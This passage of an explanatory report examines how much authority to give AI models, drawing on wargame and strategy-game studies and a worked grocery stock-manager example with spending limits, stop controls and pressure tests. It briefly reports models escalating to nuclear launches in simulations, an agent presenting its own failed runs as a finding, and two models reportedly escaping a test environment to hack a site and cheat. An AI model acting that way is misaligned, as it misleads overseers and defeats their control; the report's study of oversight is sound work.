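In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is more useful than comparing models only with each other, because people also escalate in wargames. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Touchent quotes Lamparth and colleagues as writing only that model responses "can be more aggressive". It is safer to rely on the quotation. Both 2024 studies used models that are now long out of date, so they are more useful for designing tests than for judging how current models behave.

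### Drafting plans for a commander to revise

A model can also help a commander without holding command. *COA-GPT* (2024) used a language model to draft courses of action, the outline plans that military staff prepare for a commander to choose from. The model produced a first plan within seconds, and the commander could ask for changes. The paper tested the plans in a military scenario built in StarCraft II and compared them with those of a human expert and of programs trained by reinforcement learning. It reports that the model produced sound plans faster and adapted them better.

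Speed is easy to measure, but one game scenario can't show whether the plans would work against a human enemy. GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft plans are more recent evidence that a model can set useful goals for others to carry out, but this evidence has the same limitation. Military institutions are also interested. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026) lists AI in wargaming at Marine Corps University and in NATO's Arctic wargames among its top stories for September.

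A commander's right to revise plans protects against bad ones only if the commander notices their faults. Testers could measure how often this happens by planting a known fault in some plans, such as a route over a destroyed bridge, and counting how many officers approve them. Testers would then know how much protection human approval provides when a plan arrives in seconds and the staff are busy.

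### Long plans in Civilization

In the Civilization games, players build an empire over hundreds of turns. They can win by conquest or by other means, such as completing a space programme. The game waits for each player to finish a turn, so slow reasoning is not a handicap.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families in 23 full games of Civilization VI against the built-in AI. The models won three games, all by science victory in the easier of two scenarios. They faced several rivals in each game, so a player of average strength would also lose most games, but the transcripts show clear weaknesses.

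A human player sees many warnings on the screen, whereas the models had to request information with a tool. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close anyone was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75. In 8 of 20 defeats, the model hadn't checked in the last 20 turns. A harness could provide this information automatically, although Andrews and colleagues haven't shown that more checks would win more games.

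The models also failed to carry out many of their own plans. Andrews and colleagues counted what each model had committed to do and checked the next ten turns:

score = (completed + 0.5 × partly completed) / all commitments

A model that made ten commitments, completed five and partly completed two would score 60 per cent. The four families scored between 48 and 66 per cent. Some missed commitments may be sensible changes of plan, which the formula counts as failures. Even so, the result raises doubts about much longer plans, because ten turns is only about 3 per cent of a 300-turn game.

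Long plans also require a player to accept being behind for a while. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026), a study of the similar game Freeciv, examines positions where the current score is misleading, for example because one side has made investments that have not yet raised its score. The researchers replayed the game from each position and averaged the results to determine which was better. Five leading models then had to pick the better position from pairs in which it had the lower score, and they chose correctly only 26 to 34 per cent of the time.

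Guessing would have got half of these pairs right and always trusting the score would have got none, so the models sometimes looked beyond the score, but not often enough. A language model trained on the replay results chose correctly 77.5 per cent of the time. A business owner could face the same problem with a manager who cuts maintenance or training to improve this month's profit.

Better harnesses may help. *SAGA* (2026) makes a separate plan for each of six areas, such as diplomacy and city development, so that an urgent event in one doesn't disrupt the others, and it writes down lessons after each game. On CivRealm, a test similar to Civilization, it scored higher on average than five other language-model agents, and its fifth game was better than its first on all four maps. The agents in AutoVend, by contrast, didn't clearly improve with experience.

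### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game about European powers, tests alliances more directly. Players negotiate, then all move at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. A player usually needs allies to advance but can't share the final victory with all of them.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against the same opponents. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players couldn't talk. With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be luck.

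*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern with o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which controlled less territory when players could negotiate. The models often kept communicating in simple patterns after a betrayal or a change of alliance, and o1 seemed unable to handle the number of messages. Skill at planning moves therefore didn't fully carry over to dealing with other players. Both studies are more than a year old, and newer models may negotiate better.

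The final score also doesn't show how a player treated its allies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies focus more on how the game ends than on the negotiations. Two players can finish with the same territory even if one kept every promise and the other betrayed everyone. This may not matter in a single game, but a real government has to deal with the same allies again.

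### Scoring a command decision

Command is hard to score from outcomes alone because a good decision can lead to a bad result through luck. The Freeciv researchers dealt with luck by replaying each position, but nobody can replay a real crisis, and a simulated crisis is only as reliable as its rules. Experts can judge the decision itself, but they often disagree. Even if they could predict every outcome perfectly, they could still disagree about how much risk of war a disputed territory is worth.

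In many wargames, a human umpire decides what each move achieves, and researchers have begun to give this job to models. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much the umpire's method matters, using 378 actions from nine games. Players stated their chances of success, the umpire set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Raising the target from 10 to 12 would turn rolls of 10 and 11 into failures, changing the result 10 per cent of the time.

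Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had model umpires judge the same actions twice. When a model started from a rulebook's target and could adjust it, 3 to 6 per cent of results changed in the second round. When it set the target on its own, 14 to 16 per cent changed. Averages can hide changes in individual results. A panel of four model umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the number of successes moved by only eight because 24 changed in one direction and 16 in the other.

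Epstein measured only how stable the rulings were, and a rulebook can produce consistent rulings that are wrong. Still, a report on a wargame should state how the umpire reached its decisions and how often it ruled differently on the same situation. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model won because it commanded well or because the umpire's rulings were generous.

### Why the results are not forecasts

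Payne doesn't propose that models make nuclear decisions, and warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Payne argues that the value of such simulations depends on establishing where models do and don't reason like people. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) similarly warns readers not to treat its test results as a ranking of models for nuclear advice.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that matching human decisions more closely would be enough, because people are too strange for a model to represent fully. This is a strong objection to using models to predict what a particular leader will do. It matters less when the aim is to learn how the model itself would behave, because the model is not substituting for a person.

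In the position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't by themselves show that it is safe for consequential decisions. For example, in Touchent's tests, three Claude models whose side was already winning never launched a nuclear weapon in 90 runs in Japanese, but launched 14 times in 90 runs of the same scenario in English. Testers who had seen only the Japanese runs might have concluded that these models wouldn't launch without need.

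## Deciding how much authority to give a model

No test can prove that a model is safe in a post, but an employer still has to decide what the model may do there. The answer is rarely all or nothing, because a job consists of many decisions and a model may be fit to make only some of them. An employer can work through them in this order:

1. List the decisions the role involves.
2. Find evidence of the same kind for each one.
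3. Compare the model with the cheapest rule that does the job.
4. Look at the worst run as well as the average.
5. Check how the model behaves under pressure.
6. Set spending limits, approvals, a stop control and a trial period according to what can be undone.

### Whole jobs or single decisions

*Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents* (Linford, 2026) describes a draft plan Delaware is considering that would give agents control of entire companies all at once, in a 30-month trial. The companies could own assets and bring lawsuits through their members. The trial would produce evidence that small experiments can't, but it would also let agents make some decisions before there is any evidence that they can make them well.

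Other supporters of delegation expect it to happen task by task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) predict that people will hand over each task once a model's work meets the human standard. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026), a consultant, argues that a lack of capability rarely holds companies back now. He blames approval chains and delegation rules. Some of these, he says, exist for good reason, while others are "habit wearing a compliance badge". He concedes that companies in a hurry can break controls they later wish they had kept.

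Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that organisations will set the pace of change but are more doubtful about what high scores show. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Mollick (2026), though an enthusiast, leaves open how much authority to give a model. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, under a definition that excludes most actual jobs. It adds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe, which also makes them harder for an employer to guard against.

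Much of this disagreement is about whole jobs. There is less of it about single decisions, because they differ in how easily they can be checked. Someone can check the result of a stock order within weeks, but a quarrel between two employees has no correct answer to check against.

### What the stock manager decides

Suppose a company has eight small grocery shops in one region. Its regional stock manager is leaving, and the company wants to know how much of the job a model could do. The manager has a monthly budget of $40,000 and supervises a warehouse worker and a driver.

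| Decision | How often | When a mistake shows | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder regular products | daily | within weeks | selling the surplus slowly or at a discount |
| Move stock to the shops | daily | within days | another van trip |
| Add or drop products | monthly | after one to three months | clearing the shelf at a loss |
| Bargain with known suppliers | weekly | perhaps never, if the manager lies | regaining the supplier's trust |
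| Pay a new supplier | a few times a year | when the goods fail to arrive | often impossible |
| Plan the employees' shifts | weekly | the same week | a corrected plan, if someone spots the error in time |
| Discipline or dismiss an employee | rarely | after months | often impossible |

An employer advertising the job would probably write that the manager "keeps the shops stocked", which describes only the top two rows. Most of the manager's decisions in a month are in those rows, but the rare decisions in the lower rows could do far more harm.

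### Evidence of the same kind

The closest evidence on reordering comes from AutoVend, where the simulated customers' product choices reflect real sales records. Vending-Bench 2 and E-Commerce Bench cover bargaining, though only with simulated suppliers. The company would find little evidence on managing people beyond Andon Market, where people had to prompt the model before it recommended a dismissal. A high vending score is therefore some evidence that a model can handle the tasks at the top of the table, but almost no evidence that it can manage people.

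Adding and dropping products is a more open-ended decision. The manager has to combine sales figures with shop staff's comments and a sense of what the neighbourhood might buy. Epoch AI's test of models on its own office work offers some evidence about this kind of task. In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers judged the output against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a model that met all of them could take over the task.

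The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may be less than 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the requirements they missed may be the hard ones. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

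In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. Again, none met the employee standard.

In one of the October mistakes, Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A stock manager could easily make the same error by leaving a shelf empty and concluding that nobody wanted the product.

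Epoch's results are a limited guide to the stock job because they cover a research group's tasks, and work that falls short of Epoch's standard can still save someone time. The test also supports the case for delegating gradually. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that step in its daily work.

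EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test closer to an employee's job, in which 18 models had to handle changing responsibilities over simulated nine-hour workdays while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6 per cent of the days, and 13 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. If the stock job were equally hard, Fable 5.2 would fail on about seven days of a 22-day working month.

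Even evidence of the right kind may not apply in a new workplace. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of software from the health-records company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in Epic's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The company that runs the shops should therefore test any model on their own records before relying on someone else's benchmark.

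### Comparing the model with a rule

The company can compare three arrangements by replaying the past year one day at a time, showing each only what a manager would have known that day. The cheapest is a stocking rule like AutoVend's. The second is the model working alone. In the third, the rule calculates each order and the model may change the quantity by up to 20 per cent, for example because a street festival is coming. The results below are invented and show profit before the model's fees.

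| Who orders | Average monthly profit | Worst month | Model fees per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | $9,200 | $7,900 | none |
| Model | $9,600 | $2,800 | $150 |
| Rule, with changes by the model | $9,700 | $7,400 | $150 |

After fees, the model working alone earns $250 a month more than the rule. But its average depends heavily on how often a terrible month occurs. The replay had one, in which the model kept reordering a product that was already on its way. The other 11 months averaged about $10,200. With two terrible months instead of one, the model's average would have fallen to about $8,980, which is below the rule's average even before subtracting fees.

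Using the rule with the model's changes earns $350 a month more than using the rule alone. Its worst month is also much less severe than when the model works alone, because the rule subtracts goods already on order. The company therefore has no reason to let the model handle reordering alone.

A replay can't test every decision, because the records don't show what customers would have bought if an empty shelf had been stocked, or how suppliers would have answered different emails. To test decisions that depend on those responses, the company would need a simulation or a cautious live trial.

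Simple rules can handle other parts of the job too. A fixed rota may be enough for two employees whose hours seldom change, and a list of approved suppliers removes many opportunities for fraud. Neither rule helps with interpreting a supplier's message about a late lorry, so the model's clearest advantage is in handling correspondence.

### What a few clean runs say about disasters

An average can't reveal a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and no run affects another. The probability that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest disaster rate that *n* clean runs leave open at 95 per cent confidence, set that probability to 5 per cent:

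(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model completes five runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or 45 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but five clean runs can't rule out a model that fails nearly half the time.

| Clean runs, with no disasters | Highest disaster rate they leave open |
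|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Showing that the disaster rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes 299 runs without a disaster, or 473 runs in total if one ends in disaster. At the fees Andon Labs reports for a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, 299 runs would cost about $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $242,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

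The length of a run also matters. If each run lasts a month, a 1 per cent chance of disaster per run gives an 11 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a year and a 30 per cent chance in three years.

By the same method, one terrible month in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 34 per cent. Two such months a year, or 17 per cent, would wipe out the model's lead over the rule, so the company's replay can't show which of the two is better.

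### Why real use is worse than the calculation

The calculation assumes that the runs resemble the job. If the simulated suppliers can cheat in six ways, 299 clean runs show that the model usually withstands those six, but provide almost no evidence about how it would handle a seventh.

It also assumes that the disaster rate stays the same. But a customer or supplier who finds a message that tricks the model can send it again and tell others, which makes another failure more likely. The company may also change the rate by switching to a newer model or a different reasoning effort, which the earlier runs didn't test.

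Real failures are not independent either. If the company used the same model in 20 regions, one convincing fake invoice might fool all 20 copies. Twenty human managers would probably have different habits and suspicions, and some might phone each other.

A disaster is counted only if someone recognises it. A supplier who discovers that the model invented a rival's quote may stop offering its best prices without complaining, and the company would then record no disaster that month.

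Testing in new situations helps with the first of these problems, but repeating the same simulation doesn't. That is a reason to put some of the effort into limiting the damage a disaster could do.

### Testing conduct under pressure

An agent with an easy target and honest partners has little reason to misbehave, so the company should test the model with a month in which honest work can't meet the target. It could demand a profit well above the best ever achieved while the main supplier refuses any discount. The driver could report being too ill to work a Saturday shift that a large delivery depends on. A message from an address that looks like the director's could request an urgent payment of $5,000 to a new account.

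Testers would then read the emails as well as the accounts, looking for invented quotes, pressure on the driver to work and any attempt to make the payment. Thirty trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 9.5 per cent. Thirty copies of one fake email would also test only one trick, so testers should vary the wording and the sender. The company could also send the same messages to a few human managers, because people lie and fall for fraud too, and a model that does so less often may be an improvement.

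The test should also cover the wording of the instructions. TechRepublic advises companies to treat an agent's stated objective as a control document that explicitly bans false claims to suppliers and retaliation over complaints. The company can run the pressure month with and without these bans to see whether they work.

When an agent reports a problem, someone also needs to respond. TechRepublic argues that a reporting channel like the one in Vending-Bench Arena, where management never intervened, is not oversight, because it can't change the outcome. In its own test, the company should sometimes lower the target when a model admits it can't meet it. Otherwise the model has no honest way to avoid missing the target, and its behavior is weak evidence of how it would act in a workplace where managers do adjust targets.

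### Spending limits and approvals

A spending limit can make up for evidence that the company can't collect. Suppose a disaster loses all the money the model can spend. If the model can spend the full $40,000, a 1 per cent monthly chance of disaster costs an average of $400 a month, which is more than the $350 a month that the model gains over the rule. If it can spend only $6,000 before a weekly review, the same chance costs an average of $60 a month.

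The limit also reduces the testing required. With $40,000 at stake, the model is worth having only if disasters occur in fewer than 0.875 per cent of months ($350 / $40,000), and showing that takes 341 monthly runs without a disaster. With $6,000 at stake, the threshold rises to 5.8 per cent and the number of runs falls to 50. At $150 a run, this cuts the fees from about $51,000 to $7,500. These thresholds consider only average results, so a company that a $6,000 loss would put in serious difficulty should set a lower limit.

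Ordinary software should enforce the limit, because an agent may not follow a limit that is only written in its instructions. The company might let the agent spend up to $1,500 per order and $6,000 per week, and only with approved suppliers. Without the weekly limit, the agent could split one large purchase into many small ones. A person would have to approve any other spending from the $40,000 budget.

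Supporters of delegation have a strong case here, because approvals cost money. If the director spent two hours a week checking orders, at $40 an hour, it would cost about $350 a month and cancel the model's entire gain on ordering. A director with hundreds of orders to approve would also probably stop reading them. It makes more sense to let small reorders through and have the director review the few decisions that are hard to reverse. TechRepublic suggests that a person review price changes, claims made to suppliers, refused refunds and contract terms when they exceed a set level of risk or value.

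The director should see the supplier's original email and the stock record, because the model's summary could repeat the model's mistake. Occasionally planting a bad order among the requests would show whether anyone still reads them.

### Stopping the model mid-task

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft will guide model development from 2027.

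A rule that a model must accept shutdown is useful, but people may need to stop a model because it no longer follows its rules, so they also need a stop control that works without its cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in July two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, to cheat on a security test. In the stock case, the control would block the model's email and ordering accounts, and either the director or the warehouse worker could use it.

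Stopping the model partway through a task can cause problems. For example, it might have paid for frozen food without arranging for anyone to receive it. The company needs ordinary software that keeps an up-to-date list of open orders and promises, and regular orders should continue under the stocking rule while the model is off. A rehearsal in the first week would show whether this works. An unnecessary stop would leave a grocery chain poorly stocked for perhaps a day, so staff should feel free to stop the model.

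The button is no help if nobody notices a problem. Simple alerts could flag the known failures, such as the model ordering the same product twice in a week or contacting a supplier outside the approved list.

### How long to try it

During the first month, the model should only make proposals, and a person should decide. It could then work within the limits for three more months, because a badly chosen product may take that long to show up as a loss. The company should write down beforehand what would justify more authority, such as beating the rule after fees without making a false statement to a supplier. Otherwise it may base the decision on a good first month or on what the project has already cost.

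Even after four months without a disaster, the monthly disaster rate could be as high as 53 per cent. The trial can show whether the model does ordinary work well, but not whether disasters are rare enough, so the spending limit should stay in place when the trial ends. A new version of the model should go back to only making proposals until it has repeated the replay and the pressure tests.

### The law on managing workers

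If the shops are in the European Union, the EU AI Act restricts how the company can use a model for staff decisions. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to recruit, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate workers, or to assign them tasks according to their behaviour or traits. A system that plans shifts using only contracted hours and availability may not be high-risk, but one that gives the best shifts to whoever has been late least often is.

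The Act lets employers use high-risk systems but requires them to put a competent person in charge of overseeing the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The system's provider must design it so that the overseer can override or stop it. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a manager of people may count as the provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

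The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems, as part of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A company planning around the later date can confirm it in the EU's Official Journal. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

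With some exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to have a machine alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as dismissal from a job. The human involvement has to be real, so a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it may not satisfy that rule.

### What the model may do

The company in the example could divide authority as follows. This division is based on the evidence available in December 2026 and would change if the model did well in the trial.

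| Decision | Authority | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder regular products | granted | the rule calculates; the model may change quantities by 20%; $1,500 per order and $6,000 per week |
| Move stock to the shops | granted | software checks the stock of each product first |
| Answer routine emails from shops and suppliers | granted | no new contracts or payment details |
| Bargain with known suppliers | shared | a person checks any email that cites another supplier's price |
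| Add or drop products | shared | the model proposes; the director decides each month |
| Choose a new supplier | shared | the model compares offers; a person verifies the company and pays |
| Plan shifts | shared | the model drafts from hours and availability; the director confirms |
| Evaluate, discipline or dismiss an employee | withheld | a person gathers the facts and decides |
| Change its own limits or instructions | withheld | only the director can do this |

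Under this arrangement, the model would do most of the daily work, but the company would still need someone to manage two people and handle a few important decisions a month. If nobody has time, the company should hire a part-time manager rather than give the model the authority that the table withholds.

### A post on a military staff

A brigade headquarters could work through the same steps for a model on its planning staff. The model's role might include forecasting fuel needs, planning supply convoys, drafting courses of action for the commander and recommending targets. The commander would decide separately whether to order an attack.

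Fuel forecasting is the task most like the stock job. Planners already use consumption tables, which multiply the number of vehicles by the fuel each uses in a day. A model would have to predict fuel use more accurately than those tables on records from past exercises. But AutoVend's customers never tried to empty the warehouse, whereas an enemy may attack the fuel trucks because the brigade depends on them. The retail evidence therefore applies to calculating how much fuel a brigade needs, but not to keeping it supplied under attack.

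COA-GPT and GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft II games support letting a model draft plans for officers to examine, though neither shows how those plans would fare against a human enemy. NDM Bench comes closest to testing strategic advice, but it uses only single multiple-choice questions. None of these tests offers comparable evidence on recommending targets.

Looking for rare disasters in live exercises is close to hopeless. A brigade that held two large exercises a year would need about 150 years to complete 299 without a disaster. Simulation could provide that many, but it would reveal a disaster only if it included the situation that causes it. An enemy also has a strong incentive to find that situation and create it, so the disaster rate in war could be far higher than in training.

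Pressure tests are more practical. Testers could feed the model false reports, cut its communications for an hour, or order it to hold a position it can't hold, and check whether it reports bad news accurately. They should also test the officers who approve its plans.

Some decisions within the role are much easier to undo than others. Staff can correct a fuel forecast the next morning and recall a convoy while they can still reach it by radio, but they can't recall a shell after firing it. A headquarters could therefore let a model make routine forecasts and draft plans for officers to revise, while leaving all decisions about the use of force to people. A stop control also needs more thought than in a shop, because switching off the planning model during an evacuation could itself cause deaths.

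The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though some systems, including certain defensive ones, are exempt. The directive also calls for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy.

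A language model that drafts plans isn't a weapon, so these reviews would not normally cover it, even if its advice shaped every attack. The EU AI Act doesn't apply either, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Nuclear decisions are a partial exception, because the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. For conventional operations, commanders largely decide how far a staff may rely on a model's advice, and they have very little evidence from work resembling their own.
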